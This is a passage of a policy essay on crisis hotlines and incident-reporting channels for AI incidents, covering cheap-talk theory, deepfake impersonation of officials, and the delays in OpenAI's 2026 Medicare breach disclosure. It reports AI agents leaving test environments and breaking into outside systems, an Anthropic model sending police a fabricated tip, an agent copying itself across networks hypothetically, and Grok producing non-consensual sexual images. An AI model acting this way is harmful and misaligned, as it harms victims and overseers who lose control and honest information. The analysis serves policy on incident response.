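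The warning to Russia in 2016 failed in a different way, because Moscow did reply. The CIA director raised the election interference with the head of Russia's security service in August, and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning from Barack Obama. Washington also used a cyber hotline that ran through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The two governments had opened these offices in 1988, mainly to exchange arms-control notices, and in 2013 gave them a role in cyber incidents. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Releases Report On Obama Admin Response To Russian Interference* counts at least eight messages on this line, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Russians denied the technical information they received.

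The centres carried the messages, but Washington was accusing the government it was writing to, and Moscow had no reason to help establish the facts. This supports Elmgren and Koh's view that a technical channel for AI incidents should not be used to make accusations.

### When both sides wanted to talk

The Moscow-Washington hotline shows how quickly governments can reply when they want to hear from each other. War broke out in the Middle East on 5 June 1967, and at 7:59 a.m. Washington received a message from Kosygin. It was the first substantive message on the hotline, according to the *Editorial Note* of the State Department's Office of the Historian. The same office's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* records that Lyndon Johnson approved the reply at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and Soviet operators received it two minutes later. Nearly all of the hour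 was spent deciding what to say, so faster equipment would hardly have helped.

Johnson assured Kosygin that he wanted the fighting to end quickly and asked him to urge restraint on Egypt and Syria, according to the Office of the Historian. Both governments wanted to stay out of the war, so these messages were easy to send. The American secretary of state had written to the Soviet foreign minister more than two hours before Kosygin's message arrived, so the conversation did not begin on the hotline. A leader can use the hotline to ask for restraint within minutes, but someone still has to persuade the allies who are fighting. Simon and Simon conclude in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up.

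India and Pakistan had been exchanging missile and drone strikes for days when their heads of military operations talked on 10 May 2025. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that evening that the Pakistani officer had called at 3:35 p.m. and that both sides had agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. India's foreign ministry later said the request for the call had come at 12:37 p.m. through Pakistan's embassy in Delhi, because the Pakistanis had trouble connecting the hotline. So a backup route mattered even though both officers were willing to speak. American officials had also been phoning both governments, and India disputes Donald Trump's claim to have mediated, so it is hard to say how much the two officers contributed to the truce. But they could order their armies to stop at the same hour, which an outside mediator could not do.

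Milley's call in 2020 also depended on people outside government. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to track 2 channels, which passed Chinese fears to the Pentagon. Without these channels, Milley might not have known about the fears he called to dispel.

### Whether a technical contact would do better

A technical contact could avoid some of the delay caused by missing authority. Trusted contacts need advance permissions anyway, and with them an AI evaluator in Beijing could confirm a fault on a Sunday morning while the leaders were planting trees. The permissions would have to come from the evaluator's own government, because friendship with a foreigner would not protect the evaluator from a charge of foreign influence and might make one more likely. The permissions would also cover only the evaluator's own office. After an AI incident, a regulator, a ministry, the police and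 a company could easily send Beijing as many conflicting reports as Hainan did.

Ruhl also suggests letting the recipient of a message on a text-only line confirm receipt without formally replying, an idea Freeman and McFarland take up. A junior official could then offer some reassurance without committing anyone. The operators of the 2026 AI incident channel could adopt this rule before they agree on anything harder. Confirming receipt does not guarantee cooperation, however. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the crew acknowledged the radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them.

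No contact can make a government want to talk, but a government may answer a technical contact more readily than a political one. The 1999 assurances about embassy security show that officials will sometimes settle a practical matter while their president refuses a call. Godek and Elmgren find that Washington and Beijing can sustain dialogues on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. If an AI agent were loose in a hospital network in Wuhan, China would probably see value in talking, since it would want to know which accounts to disable.

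It also matters whether the caller is giving information or asking for something. If Washington sends Beijing the addresses of eleven compromised servers, Beijing can secure them and make the hospital safer without replying. But a request to shut down a data centre or say whether an attack was deliberate fails if Beijing doesn't answer. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against lines for questions and requests than against lines for warnings.

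Technical contacts probably help most when governments disagree about what a call means. An engineer can ask whether an account has been active since 05:20 without asking anyone to excuse anything. But the question may not stay technical for long. In 2001 the American Pacific Command published a statement on its website six hours after the collision, before any Chinese official had met Prueher, and Johnson recalls that the Chinese resented it. Engineers would be more likely to get an answer if their governments let them compare findings before either side made a public accusation.

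Freeman and McFarland also want Washington to build contacts that Beijing is less likely to suspend. They recommend low-profile talks between designated officials, modelled on those that ran from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, including at times when the United States was threatening China with nuclear weapons. They also call for support for track 2 exchanges and a nonpartisan coordinator, linked to the National Security Council, who would stay when administrations changed. Both used to work for the U.S. Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges before it was shut down, so they have a professional attachment to this remedy. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, likewise argues that trust has to come first, and would reserve the hotline for true emergencies. These hotline sceptics are fairly close to the supporters of trusted contacts, and disagree with people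 who expect an agreed trigger and a staffed desk to be enough.

### Gaps in the record

Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know how past crises would have gone without hotlines. The public record probably makes hotlines look less effective than they are, because the Pentagon announces refused calls but has little reason to publicise successful ones. Freeman and McFarland say that Washington and Moscow used their line dozens of times, and in 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". However, historians can examine only some of those exchanges, and Weinberger was defending a system he helped to run.

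Another bias makes hotlines look more effective than they are, because governments use them most when both already want restraint, as in 1967. A quick answer may result from that wish rather than cause it. Most accounts of Chinese silence also come from Americans. Tang Jiaxuan writes that his ministry's official "hurriedly" met Prueher on the day of the collision, but Prueher remembers that nobody would take his calls that day.

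None of the unanswered calls to Beijing led to a war. Either other contacts were good enough or neither government wanted to fight, and there are too few cases to tell which. The delays also did unusually little harm. In 2001 the American crew was already on the ground, and there was no risk of another collision while Beijing decided what to do. During a similar twelve-hour delay, an AI agent in a foreign network could copy itself to more machines.

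## Whether a message will be believed

Even if a Chinese duty officer reads the sample notification within minutes and replies, Beijing still has to decide whether to believe its statement that no US government body ordered the intrusion. That statement is weak evidence of an accident, because a US government that had ordered the intrusion would very probably write the same thing.

### Cheap talk

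Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, commit the sender to nothing and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such messages can convey when a sender who knows the facts writes to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver can learn more when the two have similar preferences. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing from the message if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

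In most AI incidents between rivals, the two sides share some interests but not all. A government whose agent has escaped wants the victim to stop the agent, but to react more mildly than the victim would think fitting. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the sender always wants a reaction suited to an incident ten points milder. If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, the sender would report a 70 as a 60. The receiver would learn to add ten, and the sender would then understate by more.

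A cruder report works better. The sender states only whether the severity is above or below 70, and the receiver reacts to the midpoint of that range, which is 85 or 35. A sender with an incident of 65 wants a reaction of 55, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully reports the lower range. With an incident of 75, it wants a reaction of 65, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports the upper range. No finer division would keep this sender honest. If it wanted a reaction 25 or more points milder than the severity, even two ranges would not keep it honest. When a rival rates its own incident on a five-level scale like Gomez and Machado's, the recipient should probably not give much weight to the difference between neighbouring levels.

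*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) applies similar reasoning to states close to war. War harms both sides, so both would gain by revealing how strong they are and what they would fight for, and then making a deal. But each also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. In the paper's model, one state announces what it would fight over, and its rival then decides how much to take. If the first state loses nothing by making a false announcement, it does best to say whatever would lead the rival to take the least, regardless of what it would really fight over. The rival knows this, so it ignores the announcement.

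Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Russians meant it, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also did not ask London directly what Britain would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor.

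A message is more believable if a liar would lose more by sending it than an honest sender would. Governments show they are willing to fight by mobilising troops or signing alliances, although Fearon notes that such signals can raise the risk of war. A government that wants to show that an incident was an accident needs to do something that would ruin a deliberate attack, such as shutting the model down everywhere, giving up the access its agents have gained, or letting foreign engineers examine the computers involved.

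### How far a message should change a government's mind

Suppose Beijing initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to call the intrusion an accident 90% of the time if it was one, and 70% of the time if it was an attack. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, Beijing would receive 90 true messages and 70 false ones. A message would therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to about 56% (90 in 160).

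Suppose that Washington also sends a full list of the accounts its agent created, including some that the hospital in Wuhan had not found. An attacker would rarely reveal those. If such lists are sent after 90% of accidents and 10% of attacks, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 90%. The table adds two other cases and shows how the results change if Beijing starts out more suspicious. All the percentages are invented.

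| What Beijing receives | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Chance of an accident, starting from 50% | Chance of an accident, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident" | 90% | 70% | 56% | 24% |
| The same words from a sender with a record of candour | 90% | 30% | 75% | 43% |
| No message | 10% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| A full list of accounts | 90% | 10% | 90% | 69% |

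The ratio between the second and third columns determines how far Beijing should change its mind. Silence has a larger effect than the plain message, so Washington should send a denial even if it expects Beijing to doubt it. This holds only if Beijing expects a message and knows the line works, so silence during a network failure would mean very little.

### Whether people can recognise sincerity

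Supporters of trusted contacts would say that this arithmetic leaves out who sends the message. Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), argues that people who meet in person can read each other's intentions from expressions and gestures that are hard to fake. Nicholas Wheeler, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), argues that leaders of hostile states, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, can form a bond that lets them believe peaceful signals they would otherwise dismiss.

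If they are right, personal contact lowers the 70% in the table, because a sender would find it harder to lie to someone who knows them well. But leaders also misread each other in person. After first meeting Adolf Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought he could rely on Hitler's word. A sincere person may also be wrong. An American evaluator who tells a Chinese friend that the intrusion was an accident may believe it because the agency that ordered the attack told the evaluator nothing. Beijing should give the evaluator's word more weight if the evaluator has read the agent's logs.

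Fearon also allows that messages that are easy to send can become informative if the two sides deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to have reputations worth protecting. A contact who has sent twenty accurate warnings about minor faults would risk that reputation by lying in the twenty-first. The incentive to be honest is weaker in a grave crisis, when a government may decide that one successful lie is worth more than its reputation.

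A channel can also lose its credibility. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, describes the line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to keep out of each other's way. It worked at first, but the Russians began to use it for ambiguous threats. Each side came to doubt the other's messages, although the equipment worked throughout. Eventually the Russians warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. By Steins' account, the Russians misread American intentions and attacked, suffering dozens of casualties.

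### Experiments on talking and cooperation

Psychologists and economists have studied communication mostly through social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by being selfish but everyone earns more if all cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 results, in which communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by 0.46.

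If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who talked face to face cooperated more than did about 89% of those who could not communicate. For written messages, the figure is about 68%. Neither figure covers phone or video calls, which two evaluators in different countries would probably use. Communication had a stronger effect in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for regional networks.

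*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tests whether talking increases cooperation by making players feel closer, by letting them judge who is likely to cooperate, or by letting them make promises they would dislike breaking. In the experiment, communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the paper attributes roughly 74% of that increase, or about 41 points, to players judging who was likely to cooperate. This fits Holmes' claim that people can learn something about intentions by meeting. It also suggests that meetings help people find out whom to trust more than they make anyone trustworthy. A joint test would be useful to an institute even if it revealed that its counterpart was evasive.

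These games differ greatly from a crisis between states. The players are typically students who know what every outcome pays, play for small sums and decide for themselves. A government often does not know what its rival stands to gain, and the official on the phone may be under orders to lie. The games also measure whether people cooperate after talking, whereas Beijing has to judge a claim about something that has already happened. A wargame would be a closer test, although its players would still know that no real attack would follow. Some teams would have launched an attack, others would have suffered an accident, and only half would be able to call the other side.

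### Messages from impostors

Before judging whether a message is honest, the recipient has to know who sent it. In June 2025 somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the five, according to the State Department's warning to its posts abroad, quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The voice was an AI imitation of Rubio's.

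The impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to the cable reported in TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. The department suggested that its staff warn partners outside the government. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, knew of no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. Still, the impostor left messages for people who could have acted on a false warning.

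Similar attempts have followed. In January 2026 somebody impersonated Japan's defence minister, according to an Azerbaijani cybersecurity official quoted in Trend's *Deepfakes emerge as key tool in hybrid warfare*. In October, the American security company Proofpoint reported that a hacking group it links to China had posed as former White House officials and Anthropic staff in emails to AI policy experts, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The group sent those who replied to a fake website that collected their passwords. Nothing in that report suggests that the emails needed AI. But the targets are the kind of people who would belong to an expert network on AI incidents, and an attacker with one stolen account could write to the rest of the network as a trusted member.

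A video meeting can be fake even when the faces on it are familiar. In May 2026 a victim in Singapore joined what looked like a Zoom call about the Strait of Hormuz with Singapore's prime minister and president and Canada's foreign minister, and afterwards transferred at least S$4.9 million. The fraudsters had apparently chosen business people who had previously dealt with government officials. The victim discovered the fraud by contacting the real secretary to the cabinet, whom a fraudster had impersonated, according to MustShareNews' *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials*.

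The known aims in these cases were money, passwords and information, but an impostor could also cause a military crisis. In 2008 a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and Pakistan put forces on high alert. *Telephone call authentication*, a blog post, recounts this hoax and an example of the opposite error, in which Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a member of Congress, hung up on the real Barack Obama because she thought he was a prankster. Convincing AI voices make both errors more likely. They also give a government that does not want to talk a plausible excuse for hanging up.

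### Ways to check the sender

The simplest defence is to end the call and ring back. *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Interpol recommended this to the public in a 2026 campaign. The person receiving the call should use a number they already trust, never one the caller supplies, so governments need to exchange direct numbers beforehand. Ringing back fails if an attacker controls the phone line or the other side's network is down.

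Interpol also advises families to agree on a code phrase, according to UA.News' *Interpol Issues Warning About Fraud Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Two offices could do the same, but an eavesdropper who heard the phrase once could reuse it. A sealed list of codes, each valid for one message, would be safer. Steins suggests tying preset codes to particular statements, such as "No launch detected", which would also reduce the risk of mistranslation. Using a second route adds protection because an attacker then has to control both, so in the sample notification the day's code travels separately from the message.

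Steins also proposes that crisis devices check the sender's fingerprint, iris or voice before sending a message. He rates iris scans as highly secure and hard to misuse, and voiceprints as the easiest to misuse of the four methods he compares. But the sender's government controls the device, so the recipient would still have to trust that government about who used it.

The most ambitious proposal is CATALINK, a communication system for the leaders of states with nuclear weapons. Participants in meetings at Stanford University conceived it in 2019, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would route it, using a worldwide radio network if the internet or the power grid failed. Text would arrive within minutes, more slowly than speech, but an impostor would gain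 nothing by imitating a voice.

CATALINK protects against impostors with encryption keys, long strings of characters that both sides must enter before they can write to each other. Representatives have to exchange the keys in person, so an impostor who imitated a president perfectly still could not join the system. Each country would also build its own devices from published designs and parts it trusts, because neither the United States nor China would put a rival's hardware in its leader's office.

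CATALINK does not yet exist as a working system. The institute still called it a blueprint in December 2025, and *The CATALINK Brief (2026)* lists technical development and building a diplomatic coalition among the next steps. Switzerland and Germany fund the work, but the system needs support from most of the nuclear-armed states. It is also meant for leaders and senior officials, so an evaluator in Jakarta would be unlikely to have a Puck.

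Two evaluators who meet at a joint test can compare encryption keys on their phones in a minute, write down each other's direct numbers and hand over a list of codes. Personal meetings therefore help with authentication even if Holmes is wrong that people can read sincerity in a face. Authentication only confirms the sender, so a message that certainly comes from Washington may still be a lie.

### Supporting a claim without giving away secrets

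*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with information that a sender can withhold but not fake. A government needs the second kind after an accident, and some of it is safe to share because it concerns the victim's own computers. The account names and times in the sample notification, for example, expose almost nothing about how the model works. An attacker that sent a complete list of accounts would also lose its hidden access. But an attacker could give up two accounts to protect a third, so Beijing should become more suspicious if its engineers find one that Washington left out.

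The company may not want to release the logs that would show why the agent left its test environment. It could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the full logs, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send Beijing only that. If inspectors read the logs months later, they can tell whether anyone has edited them since. The fingerprint does not prove that the logs were genuine when it was made, so it is most useful if it arrives in the first hours, before anyone has had much time to forge them.

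A third option is to let an outsider see more than the rival government is allowed to. An engineer whom both sides accept could examine the agent's instructions at the company's office and report only whether anyone had told it to enter a hospital. The engineer would not need the model's weights, and the company could hide irrelevant instructions. Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on an engineer during a crisis, so they would have to choose one in advance. If Washington also promised in advance to hand over account lists, Beijing would have good reason to be suspicious of a later refusal, which might otherwise be ordinary secrecy.

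Intelligence is harder to use as proof because sharing it can reveal how it was collected. If Washington told Beijing the exact minute when a criminal group in Shenzhen gave an AI agent its orders, Beijing would start looking for the American wiretap. Washington could instead suggest which server logs to examine and let Chinese investigators find the orders, but even that hint might reveal where American intelligence was listening.

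Some secrets lose their value if a government shares them at all. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japanese leaders knew from excellent intelligence that Russia was weaker in the region than the Russians thought. According to Fearon, they could not just announce how good their own forces were, because the Russians would not have believed them, and revealing what they knew was unthinkable. A flaw in an AI model is easier to disclose, because it is of little use to an attacker once every copy has been repaired. The developer could fix the model first and explain the fault to Beijing a few days later. The explanation would come too late for Beijing's first decision, but it might still persuade Beijing to reverse a retaliatory measure such as a ban on the company's products.

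## Who learns of an incident first, and whether people can act in time

A message that arrives after the decisions it was meant to affect is useless, even if Beijing believes it. Some critics of direct contacts think messages about AI incidents will nearly always arrive too late, because software acts in milliseconds and officials need hours. Supporters reply that the contacts are for after the first damage, when governments have to identify the cause, avoid retaliating against the wrong party and coordinate repairs.

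### The flash crash of 2010

The crash that Audrey Tang uses as an example supports parts of both arguments. According to a September 2010 report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, American share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. At 2:45 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a widely used stock index future for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied and began to recover.

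Other automatic limits, the circuit breakers for the whole stock market, did not trigger that day because they required a larger fall. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Afterwards, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The regulators took almost five months to report on the causes, and in 2015 British police arrested a trader in west London whom American prosecutors accused of contributing to the crash. How much he contributed is still disputed. Calls between people were useless in the first minutes, but the exchanges needed them to undo the trades, and the Americans needed British help to make the arrest.

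### How much time an AI incident leaves

Attacks on computer systems usually last longer than a market crash, though AI is shortening them. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November 2026 that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. An Australian government advisory covered in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes attack timelines shrinking from days to hours. A duty officer can warn a colleague abroad within ten hours, but a ministry could easily take that long to approve a statement.

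Official advice relies on software for the first minutes of an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". A hospital following this advice might let software suspend one suspicious account at three in the morning and have an engineer restore it twenty minutes later if the alarm was false, but it should not let the software disconnect intensive care. Somebody also has to ask whose agent was behind the account and whether the same agent has entered the systems of a hospital in the next country, because the software can't determine this.

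The best-known AI incident of 2026 lasted long enough for people to act. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to a lawsuit by the state of California described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. Each step may have taken milliseconds, but OpenAI's engineers could have stopped the operation on the second day if they had known about it.

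### The dates

The table covers six incidents in which AI models acted on outsiders during their developers' tests or training. A dash means the accounts cited below give no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or its government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini and outside companies | May | — | — | September |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
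| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September; staff read it on 11 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, before OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part later that month |
| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | — | — |
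| OpenAI's agent and New South Wales | Around the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

Hugging Face was the only victim that clearly knew before the developer. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the date of that discovery as 20 July. OpenAI admitted its role in July, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and published the technical report on 26 August.

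Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Another of its models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July, and nobody detected this for 72 days, as Anthropic acknowledged and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports. The police had the message from the start, but to detect the incident they would have needed to know that an AI model had written it, and perhaps only Anthropic's records could show that.

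Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had carried out a breach in May, according to TechRadar's contributor. bzh.life's Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* says the model got into the systems of three companies and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's incidents began a month earlier, so the known order of events depends on what each company has disclosed.

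### Twelve weeks and an email

The Medicare incident has the fullest public record, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by the hour. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so the delay is sometimes given as 83 days and sometimes as 84.

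OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI waited another four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The company used AI to help write it, according to a Guardian story relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

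Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email that day. The cybersecurity team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, during a daily sweep of the inbox. The team started checking the claim on Monday, and on Tuesday it confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, at 5:26 that afternoon and took the portal offline at six. By then 88 days had passed since the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it.

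The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September. The next day it helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later. Contacts made beforehand ought to remove this kind of delay. An Australian analyst who had the right engineer's number could have asked for the logs on Wednesday morning.

Word also spread slowly inside the Australian government. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, heard on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon an adviser in the responsible minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, and offered to "circle back with them next week". The adviser thought Monday would do, because "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's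 general manager contacted the security chief soon afterwards. Australia's institute had no part in the first nine days of an AI incident in its own government, although AI safety institutes are supposed to be the hubs of the expert networks that Just Security and others propose. If a foreign institute had called it on 15 September to ask about the breach, the caller would have learned nothing.

Some of the correspondence was about publicity. On 18 September a ministerial adviser noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and promised to publish more within six or twelve business days, depending on how much investigation they needed. The security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual agreement. Wanting to repair the portal and check the logs first was reasonable. But private contact between a company and an agency also lets them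 agree to stay silent, and operators of similar portals can't check their own systems for a problem they haven't heard about. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

### The hearing on 6 October

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts before speaking to the affected organisations, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

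Committee members also asked why nobody had contacted a minister. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties". Supporters of trusted contacts would also have advised them to do that. But OpenAI's staff apparently knew no such counterpart, or did not use one, and sent their message to an inbox for people without a direct contact.

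High-level contact did not get the government an earlier warning. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the company formally notified the government, according to Head Topics. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then. Either Altman had not heard about it, in which case OpenAI needed a better way for its engineers to inform its leaders, or he did not mention it, in which case a friendlier relationship with Marles might not have been enough.

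Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not, and notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. He credited the monitoring with helping OpenAI warn the government of New South Wales about another breach in less than 48 hours. This account comes from the company's own testimony, given a few days after the event. If it is accurate, OpenAI cut its delay from twelve weeks to two days within a month, without a treaty or new law.

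Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said the company would report any misaligned activity to the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but published neither the review nor its findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses early. These would resemble Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. Albanese also promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose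 large penalties. Australian police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Where the time went

The prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to decide to report it. The report then spent the remaining nine days inside the Australian government. A perfect contact between OpenAI and the government would have saved about a week, unless it had also made OpenAI willing to report sooner. It might have done so if engineers share unfinished findings more readily with people they know.

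Machine speed accounts for almost none of the 92 days. It would have mattered if the agent had caused irreversible harm in its first minutes, when only an automatic limit could have helped. Slow detection was the largest cause of the delay and is the hardest for outsiders to fix. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 dedicated processors, costing more than $500,000 a day. No foreign regulator has those records, and few could afford to search them. Detection took even longer in the Philadelphia case, at 72 days. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it ended, with help from the victim's public announcement.

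OpenAI's decision to wait is easier to change. The company told ITPro that it spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A deadline like those in the reporting laws would limit that time, but only if it ran from the first credible suspicion. If it ran from the end of the investigation, a company could investigate for as long as it liked. Services Australia repeated much of the checking anyway and confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting, so the two sides could have done the work together in the middle of August.

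The lack of a counterpart caused the least delay, but the same gap would be much more serious in a faster crisis. A warning about a forged speech or a failing power grid would be worthless after 36 hours in an unread inbox. If OpenAI had asked for an acknowledgement within half an hour, as in the sample notification to Beijing, it would have known by early morning in Canberra that it needed another route.

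### Grok, which everybody could see

In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The images appeared in public, so nobody had to detect the incident. The authorities each responded under their own laws and at their own pace.

| Date in January 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images |
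| 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator | Contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

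On 14 January X announced limits on editing pictures of real people and said it would block users from creating some revealing images in places where they are illegal. Grok's restrictions therefore still depended partly on the user's location. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, three days before the Commission opened its formal case.

The regulators may have compared notes in private, but they made no joint demand. Direct contacts could have helped them share measurements of how many images Grok was producing and test together whether X's changes worked. Malaysia's engineers presumably tested the changes before restoring access, and their results would have been useful to the European Commission. Contacts could not have made the laws match, and a joint response might have been slower. Indonesia blocked Grok without having to persuade anyone else, which gave Indonesians some protection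 while the Commission was still collecting documents.

### Contacts with companies or with other governments

No government appears to have learned first of any of the six developer incidents. No American official appears in Information Age's timeline of the Medicare breach, which covers the first nine days after the email in detail. Australia and the United States are close allies whose signals agencies have shared intelligence for decades, so their direct contacts are about as good as two governments can have. Those contacts were no help while the facts were in a company's files in San Francisco. For incidents like these, a phone number at OpenAI that somebody answers at night would help the Australian government more than another number in Washington.

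Australian ministers seem to agree. Marles called engagement with frontier companies one of the review's central recommendations, and Australian cybersecurity agencies want those companies to train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence". But Australia also hopes for investment from the same companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An official who depends on a developer for warnings, and whose colleagues want it to invest in data centres, may hesitate to punish it for a late one. It would be safer to have a security team receive the warnings and a separate regulator set the penalties.

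Few countries can expect the attention that Australia got from OpenAI, which has staff there and sent a senior executive to apologise. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind, and its notice to a ministry in a small state might well go to another inbox that nobody reads. American guidance does little for the organisations that receive these notices. In mid-October three US agencies published practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI, but TechRadar's contributor, who helped found a security company, objects that they are written mainly for developers. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an AI agent when it was hit. A shared regional desk could receive notices for several small countries and find the right engineer in each.

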